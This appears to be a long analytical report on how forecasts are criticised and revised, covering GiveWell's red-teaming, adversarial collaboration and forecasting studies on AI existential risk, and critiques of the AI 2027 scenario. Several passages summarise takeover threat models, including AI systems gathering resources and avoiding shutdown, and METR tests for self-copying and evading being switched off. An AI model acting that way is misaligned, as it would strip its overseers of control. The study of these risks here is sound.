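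The reviewers were also wrong at least once about the direction of an error. They noticed that vaccination rates in parts of Nigeria seemed to have been rising quickly before the cash incentives began. If so, GiveWell was crediting the incentives with vaccinations that would have happened anyway, and was overrating the programme by about 10%. GiveWell then looked at more recent surveys and concluded that rates were rising more slowly than it had assumed, which made the programme look 8–20% better. The red team had picked a figure worth checking, but GiveWell would have made its estimate worse by adopting the criticism without checking it.

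GiveWell also missed a possible problem with the vitamin A estimates during the exercise. Somebody later pointed out signs of publication bias in the underlying studies, meaning that studies with disappointing results may never have been published.

It is harder to say whether the review made GiveWell more accurate, because nobody can observe how many children in Chad would have died without the extra money. Suppose one source gives four deaths per thousand children and another gives ten, and GiveWell moves from the first figure to the average, seven. The new estimate is closer to the truth if the true figure is above 5.5 and further away if it is below. Consulting a second source is sensible when neither is clearly better, but the change alone doesn't show that the estimate became more accurate.

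GiveWell's red-teaming also had no comparison group. Five researchers given two more weeks on each charity, without being told to attack anything, might have found the same discrepancy in the data for Chad. GiveWell could test this by randomly choosing half of its next large grants for red-teaming and giving the others the same amount of ordinary research. Before and after this work, staff would predict figures that independent surveys would later measure, such as how many households treat their water. GiveWell already pays for some such surveys, and it plans to compare its vaccination estimates with the coverage that programmes achieve. The main obstacle is staff time, which is also why GiveWell has tried using AI as a critic, according to its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026).

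| Study | Method | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and Sandberg | Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus | Quality of plans, with no true answer | The first two beat their members' average; consensus did not |
| Nemeth and colleagues, 2001 | Real or role-played dissent | Number and quality of solutions | Real dissent did better |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) | Real disagreement and devil's advocacy | One-sided search for information | Real disagreement reduced it more |
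| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) | Real disagreement, divided evidence | Choice of the best candidate | 7% without dissent, 26% with it, 62% if a dissenter was right |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Rotating advocates, divided evidence | Choice of the best option | More evidence discussed, no detectable gain in decisions |
| Waddell and colleagues | Devil's advocacy, divided evidence | Decision quality | Better decisions, more friction |
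| Minson and colleagues | Pairs agreeing on a figure | Error in estimates | Discussion beat trading numbers |
| Dhami, Belton and Mandel | Analysis of competing hypotheses | Bias and error on a task with a known answer | Mixed on bias, possibly more error |
| Veinott, Klein and Wiggins | Premortem | Confidence in a plan | Confidence fell |
| GiveWell | Red team, no comparison group | Changes in grants | About $37m added and $20m withheld |

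## Experiments with people who disagree about AI risk

Researchers have brought together people who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, rewarded them for arguing, and recorded how far their forecasts moved. GiveWell's staff could settle many of their arguments by finding a newer survey, but no survey exists that could settle this one.

### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" for a joint project in which opponents agree on what evidence would settle their disagreement. In an ordinary scientific dispute, each side runs the experiment it expects to support its view, and the other side finds flaws in it. Adversarial collaborators choose the test together before anyone knows the result. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe this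 as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests, and they have tried a version in which AI helps.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that experiments with people who disagree often have a neutral umpire, who encourages each side to describe the other's view fairly and then to say in advance which findings would change its mind. Suppose the analyst and Daniel disagree about whether an approval office would be slow. They could agree to look up how long a medicines regulator took to process its last 50 urgent applications. If most took longer than a fortnight, the analyst would exempt small companies from the rule, and if most didn't, Daniel would stop complaining about delay.

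It can be hard to find a test on which the two sides expect different results. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, describes this problem. One theory may clearly predict an experiment's result, while another makes a prediction only with extra assumptions, so its supporters aren't confident in the prediction. Researchers who insist on a test that every theory can address may end up testing something peripheral.

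Scientists seldom give up a theory, even after seeing experimental results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. People who disagree about what AI will be like in 2100 have no results to look at, so it would be surprising if they changed their minds more.

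### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half domain experts, and 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward gave participants a reason to share good arguments they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

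The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Critics blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird thought teams talked less as the months went by.

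Experts and superforecasters had similar overall accuracy on the 38 resolved questions analysed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but the results differed by subject. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A forecaster who generally expected slow change would have been more accurate about hydrogen prices but less accurate about AI.

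Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no change would be right about human survival every year until an extinction happened, so that rule's good record offers little reassurance about extinction risk.

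### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for a concerned group and 11 for a sceptical group. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All the sceptics had taken part in the tournament, where they had given AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability below 1% and explained their reasons well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

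The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy produced less than a trillion dollars a year.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Members of both groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with somebody from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and asked the two people to summarise each other's views, then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

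| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they had become less worried because of how governments or the public were responding to AI risk. One of these three had also thought harder about regulation, possibly because of the project. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and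 the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

The study had no comparison group of people who made forecasts over the same two months without meeting the other side. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of even this small movement, including the five-point fall in the concerned group's median, came from the discussion.

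The groups disagreed much less about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe drop in human well-being within the next thousand years.

| When AI causes at least one of the bad outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
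| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, but the concerned group also thought it much more likely that AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill everyone.

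### Whether each side could state the other's case

The two groups might have failed to converge because they misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments each side had made. They grouped the answers under headings and compared each side's account of its own case with its opponents' account of it.

The accounts were similar. Both groups reported, as part of the sceptics' case, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The concerned group's case had six headings, and the sceptics' version included five of them:

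- Past frequencies are a poor guide to unprecedented technology.
- AI is progressing fast.
- Systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down (this is called instrumental convergence).
- Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want.
- Competition makes developers careless.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first heading, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission is serious because this argument reverses the sceptics' own main argument. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival instead requires five safeguards to work, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 0.8⁵, or about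 33%, and the risk is 67%. A sceptic who knew the concerned group's other five arguments could still have missed that the group regards survival as the outcome that needs explaining. But the report quotes only three words from one concerned participant under that heading, so the sceptics may have missed the point because hardly anyone made it.

The concerned group left things out too. Its version of the sceptics' case had no heading for the argument that 2100 is too soon, although timing turned out to be one of the main sources of disagreement. Elsewhere in the survey, two of its members did mention that fitting AI into the economy might take a long time.

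This was not an Ideological Turing Test, because the researchers, rather than the people who held the view, judged the answers. The researchers also knew which group had written each answer, and answers with similar headings can differ greatly in wording. One sceptic, writing on behalf of the concerned group, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Only the concerned participants could have said whether this was good mimicry or a caricature. The researchers could have mixed the sceptics' answers with genuine ones and asked the concerned group to tell them apart.

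The fortnightly calls came closer, because each person summarised the other's view to someone who could correct it. But the researchers asked participants only how satisfied they were with the other group, not directly whether it had understood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, though some people in the project complained of being misunderstood. The survey is good evidence that each side knew most of the other's main arguments, but weaker evidence that each understood why the other found those arguments convincing.

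### What one answer is worth

Participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, of which 33 became questions for a ten-minute forecast and four for an hour-long one. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

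Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it did. To be consistent, she must raise her forecast if it doesn't happen, to

(0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) / 0.8 = 0.297, or 29.7%.

On average, she expects her forecast to stay at 25%, because a fifth of 6.2% plus four-fifths of 29.7% is 25%. If she expected anything else, she should change her forecast now. The answer is still useful because her new forecast will be better informed. At present she should expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Once she knows the answer, she should expect 0.1787, an improvement of 4.7%. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce her score to zero.

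Rosenberg and colleagues call this improvement the value of information. They measured it on a logarithmic scale, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, the uncertainty in a forecast *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

With logarithms to base 2, her uncertainty is 0.811 now, 0.335 if the event happens and 0.878 if it doesn't. The average of the last two, weighted by her probabilities of 20% and 80%, is 0.769. Learning the answer would reduce her uncertainty by 0.042 on average, or 5.2% of what the oracle could tell her.

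This is typical of the best questions the project found. For at least half of the concerned participants, the most informative question was worth 5.3% or more of the oracle's answer, and for at least half of the sceptics, 9.5% or more. These figures are probably too high. They come from picking each person's best result out of 37 forecasts, most of them hasty, and the highest of many rough estimates tends to be an overestimate. No single question that resolves by 2030 did as well across a whole group. The best one was worth 2.4% to the median concerned participant, and the best one for the sceptics was worth 1.2%. (A question with a later date, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, was worth 8.9% to the median concerned participant.)

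Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people on its own side would change their estimates of the risk. The concerned group would be much less worried if at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) said that their estimates had halved. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their forecasts. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

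The answers to some popular questions would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030. Another was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their deployment, to which the concerned group gave a probability of 80% and the sceptics 10%. This doesn't show that requirements like the one the memo's author proposes are useless. A law that reduces the risk may pass only because AI has become alarming, and a forecaster who takes both effects into account could leave her estimate unchanged.

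### How the best crux would narrow the gap

The answer to a question can inform both sides without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the "value of discrimination", which is how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer. They did this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The best crux on this measure was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The researchers illustrate the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

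| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To find the expected gap, the researchers combined the two probabilities of the finding into one of 22.2%, using the geometric mean of the odds. They report that the gap would shrink by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. They calculated that percentage as the fall in a logarithmic measure of disagreement, then applied it to the 22.7 points. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by probability, gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7, so the best crux removes about one point by either method.

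Blake hardly changes his view whatever METR finds. If METR finds the abilities, the gap widens by more than seven points, because Yael becomes more worried and Blake does not. The gap is still expected to narrow on average, because METR is more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but the median sceptic sees only a 1% chance of that happening.

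The narrowing also depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If both gave it 31.5%, the expected gap would be 22.7 points, the same as now, because neither can expect their own forecast to move on average. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. So a crux can bring two such people closer, on average, only if their predictions for the next few years already differ. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often made similar short-term predictions about AI and still disagreed about extinction, which helps explain why good cruxes were so hard to find.

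People could also dispute the answer. One sceptic, James, pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post was confused by the detailed criteria, one of which seemed much harder than the others for models that need specialised hardware. Some in the concerned group said that even a clear positive finding would reassure them, because it would mean the tests had caught the danger in time.

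### An hour with a persuasive speaker

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 moved people's estimates much faster. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

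*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if nobody did much to hold back AI companies. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

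| How much people already knew about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' result comes from only two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be chance. The trend across the other groups is clearer and fits the 2023 result. An argument should change people's views most when they first hear it, and the 2023 participants had mostly heard the arguments before.

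The study has no comparison group, and the speaker and his questioner wrote it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average change is too high. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who chose to attend an event with that title are not typical, and that some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after the talk. A moderator who raises other people's objections is closer to a devil's advocate than to an authentic dissenter, although Kestin and Soares describe the conversation as two-sided.

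People also became more confident. Newcomers gained the most confidence, and people who raised their estimates tended to gain more than those who did not. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. But a fluent speaker could make an audience feel surer whether or not he was right. A useful follow-up would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally fluent sceptic. If newcomers' estimates rose 12 points after hearing Soares and fell 12 points after hearing the sceptic, their estimates would depend mostly on which speaker they heard.

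### Why the two groups did not converge

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the disagreement in 2023 reflected broader differences in worldview. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. They started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

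Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed this explanation. One objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, the difference may be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence favors the other side. This seems right, so the groups' styles of argument could as easily be a result of their disagreement about AI as a cause of it.

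The superforecasters' refusal to change their views is some evidence against the concerned group's case, but not much. One reader went further, writing that if an argument doesn't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. This would be more convincing if the superforecasters had a better record on AI. They gave lower probabilities than the experts to the AI progress that occurred, and short-term accuracy had almost no connection with views about extinction.

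Social influence may also have played a part, since each group would learn a lot from a change of mind among its own peers. People might follow their peers to fit in, or because they trust them to have noticed something. The researchers think trust is more likely, but the study can't separate the two. Trust could keep the groups apart even if everyone is honest, because an argument that should persuade both sceptics and superforecasters might fail if they all wait for other superforecasters to change their minds first.

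The choice of participants made convergence less likely. The institute recruited sceptics whose tournament forecasts were below 1%, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher. The concerned participants included people who work on AI safety, most of whom had presumably heard the usual objections and rejected them. Because the project was set up to study strong disagreement, it left out most people with forecasts of 3% or 8%, who might have moved further in either direction. Its results are therefore poor evidence of how eight weeks of discussion would affect an undecided civil servant's views.

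The lack of outcomes probably matters more than any of these, though no experiment has tested it. In the consciousness project, researchers could run an experiment to see which theory predicted the result. In 2023, nothing that happened during the eight weeks could show either group that it was wrong about 2100. Researchers could test this by running the same project on a question that resolves within months, with participants who disagree just as strongly and see partial results as they come in. If they still didn't converge, worldview or social influence would look more important.

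A policy analyst may not need the two groups to converge, because many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the median concerned participant. One participant wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance. With a world population of eight billion, a 1% chance of losing 60% of people amounts to 48 million expected deaths. But someone who accepts that figure can still oppose the memo if he thinks an approval office would do nothing to reduce it.

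## How AI forecasts and policy proposals have been criticised and revised

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes step by step how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, so it is easier to check than a forecast about 2100. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, offered money to critics, answered the most thorough of them, changed its forecasts and then graded its own predictions for 2025.

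### What the scenario claimed

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain's systems become superintelligent over the rest of the year. Whether they then kill everyone depends on what governments do.

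The year 2027 in AI 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, though many people took it for their central estimate. A median, the date by which a forecaster gives an event an even chance, can be much later. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest over later years, has a mode of 2027 and a median in 2030. When the scenario came out, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030.

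In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing. He also said that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The authors had drawn partly on war games. They compared their task to the American military's games about a war over Taiwan, which help officers prepare even though nobody can predict how such a war would go.

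They also published two models to explain why 2027 was plausible. The simpler one used METR's measurements of "time horizons". An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In early 2025 the best system had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. The modellers estimated how fast this figure would grow and how high it had to get before an AI counted as a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated that it had to reach ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic estimated a month and a half, so they could agree about the trend and still disagree widely about the date.

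### A physicist runs the model backwards

The authors say hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario, but reviewers could not find programming errors by reading the text alone. The first long critique of the code was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025). titotal admits having planned to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, until almost a million people had visited the website.

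titotal's main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. The authors gave a probability of about 40% to 45% to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for an endless series of doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

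The time horizon on this curve becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. titotal pointed out that this would be true even of an AI that could only do a nanosecond's work. The timing also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which the original model treated as certain. If each doubling takes 8% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months, and if it takes 15% less, after 30 months.

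METR had only 11 data points, which were too few to determine how the trend would continue. titotal fitted two curves to them, and both fit almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months.

One of the authors' arguments for faster growth was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them, but this turned out to support slower growth. Suppose two models came out 12 months apart, but the company finished the first seven months before its release and the second only one month before. The company then took 18 months to make the improvement, not 12, so real progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland removed the argument.

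The most productive test was to run the model backwards. In the model, AI tools were already making AI research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without them, and that figure would climb steeply as the tools improved. titotal ran the simulation back to 2022 and got about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down that year. Analysts can run any model of a trend backwards to look for errors, without waiting to see whether its forecasts come true.

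titotal made a mistake too, accusing the authors of leaving a parameter out of their write-up when it was in a table. They pointed this out and titotal apologised. Lifland had read the critique before publication, which probably kept other errors out of it.

### What the authors changed

Lifland replied within hours. He announced a $500 payment to titotal, agreed with several points and said the critique would not significantly move the authors' overall median. He later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

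The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, traces the strange result for 2022 to a bug. Lifland intended the extra speed from AI to grow by a steady proportion, from 0.1 now to 7.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, it should be the geometric mean of those two numbers, 0.87, which makes research 1.87 times as fast. The code instead took the geometric mean of the total speeds, 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The model therefore greatly overestimated how much AI sped up its own development early on.

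Fixing this bug alone moved the median arrival of the superhuman coder back by nine months. When the authors also fixed faults found by a second paid critic, Peter Johnson, and a few they had noticed themselves, the median in the simpler model went from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call this change substantial but normal for a young field, and they still reject the claim that their model is "bad".

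A model's output is not the same as its maker's opinion. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives each man's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a later milestone than the superhuman coder:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
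| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his move to 2033 partly to the corrections and partly to a METR trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. His move to 2035 came from a new model. Kokotajlo said in November that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Criticism therefore explains some but not all of the movement. Both men have updated their forecasts since.

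Commentators can easily give critics or events too much credit for a revised forecast. According to the AI 2027 authors' own record, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared. The blogger Zvi, who praised titotal's work in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, attributed the move to events since publication.

Fixing a real error also doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because errors can cancel out. The authors found an example in their own model. Its exponential version fitted METR's oldest data points fairly well, but the fit got worse without a bug that had misstated research speed. The bug had been compensating for a doubling time that was too short for those years.

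### What the authors would not change

In response to titotal's main objection, the authors conceded that their reasoning about faster-than-exponential growth was underdeveloped. After thinking it through, they decided they should have given such growth more weight than 45%, which moved them further from titotal's position.

One of their two arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by METR's definition, have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, growth has to outrun any exponential at some point. They now endorse this argument, but in the original write-up they had called it unclear whether this would happen, and titotal had remarked that they weren't willing to endorse their own argument.

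The other argument is that later doublings should come more easily because they depend on different skills. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly takes planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes. Someone who learns to do these things on one long project can do them on the next. titotal suspects the reverse for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur can get through a week's work by copying but would need experience to do a year's work.

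The authors also respond to the nanosecond objection. They say that if an AI could only do a nanosecond's work, its next doubling would take much longer than 4.5 months, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This means the curve isn't absurd, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right rate, and the authors say they remain highly uncertain about that.

Lifland made one attempt to keep his preferences from influencing his estimates. He estimated how hard various doublings would be before working out what his estimates implied for the model, so he could not have adjusted them to produce a particular date. They implied that each doubling needs 7% less progress than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. He rightly calls this weak evidence, since he knew which side of the argument he was on.

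### Rival scenarios and bets

As well as seeking criticism, the AI Futures Project ran a contest for alternative scenarios. titotal entered one called *Slopworld* but said it was not a forecast, and declined to offer an alternative model because it would also be very shaky. A critic can find a bug in a model without making a forecast, but without one from titotal, nobody can compare titotal's accuracy with the project's on when a superhuman coder will arrive.

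Bets force a critic to commit. The AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* describes a bet with the researcher Jan Kulveit, who thinks the scenario will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older forecast by Kokotajlo. If, as of April 2028, the new scenario is at least as accurate as the older one, Kulveit pays $800. Otherwise he receives $100. He should expect to make money only if he is more than about 89% sure that he is right. Named judges, including Philip Tetlock, may decide the outcome, along with the three best AI systems at the time.

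This is much like adversarial collaboration, because the two sides agreed on the test, the date and the judges in advance. Good cruxes are also scarce in both. The authors complained that most of the bets people offered depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028, so they would learn little more from ten such bets than from one.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65.

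That figure depends on how the authors averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors instead averaged by category, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 0.58 and 0.66. They deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method, but an outside grader would have been better still.

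The individual results varied a great deal:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation was to reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's got there by October.
- The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors now think the lead was two months at most.

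Most of the predictions without numbers held up, but they were also easier to get right. The authors admit that one passage was already true when they published it. A reader objected that they had never defined "frequently" in their claim about companies updating their models, and asked how they could grade a company's lead without naming the company.

If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the predicted speed, the events of 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would become about 32 months (21 / 0.65), ending in December 2027. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

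A later post, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), re-evaluated the predictions and estimated that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This was still much faster than someone who expected AI to stall would have predicted.

### Whether the critic found the parts that were wrong

titotal examined only the timeline models, so some of the worst predictions were never under attack.

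| Part of the work | titotal's criticism | What 2025 showed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-exponential time horizons | Weak reasons, and an arbitrary rate | Pace of 1.04, which doesn't settle the dispute |
| Graph of time horizons that the authors publicised | The model had not produced it | Pace of 0.66 |
| AI's effect on the speed of research | Impossible values for the past | Behind pace, mainly because the starting estimate was too high |
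| SWE-bench Verified score | None | Far behind |

The criticism of the graph is titotal's clearest success. The authors had posted new results on the graph as modest support for their forecast, but titotal showed that it misrepresented their model, because no version of the model had produced the curve. While preparing their reply, the authors found that the graph also contained a bug, which made the curve rise too steeply in 2025.

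The pace of 1.04 doesn't settle the dispute about growth. The rival curves had barely separated by the end of 2025, so later measurements are needed to tell which is right. The figure comes from comparing METR's measurements with those runs of the April 2025 model that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. With a starting time horizon of 15 minutes, a doubling time of 4.5 months and no help from AI with research, ordinary exponential growth gives a time horizon of 60 minutes after nine months, while the model's curve gives about 65. After three years, the figures are 64 hours and nearly 10,000 hours (about five years of full-time work).

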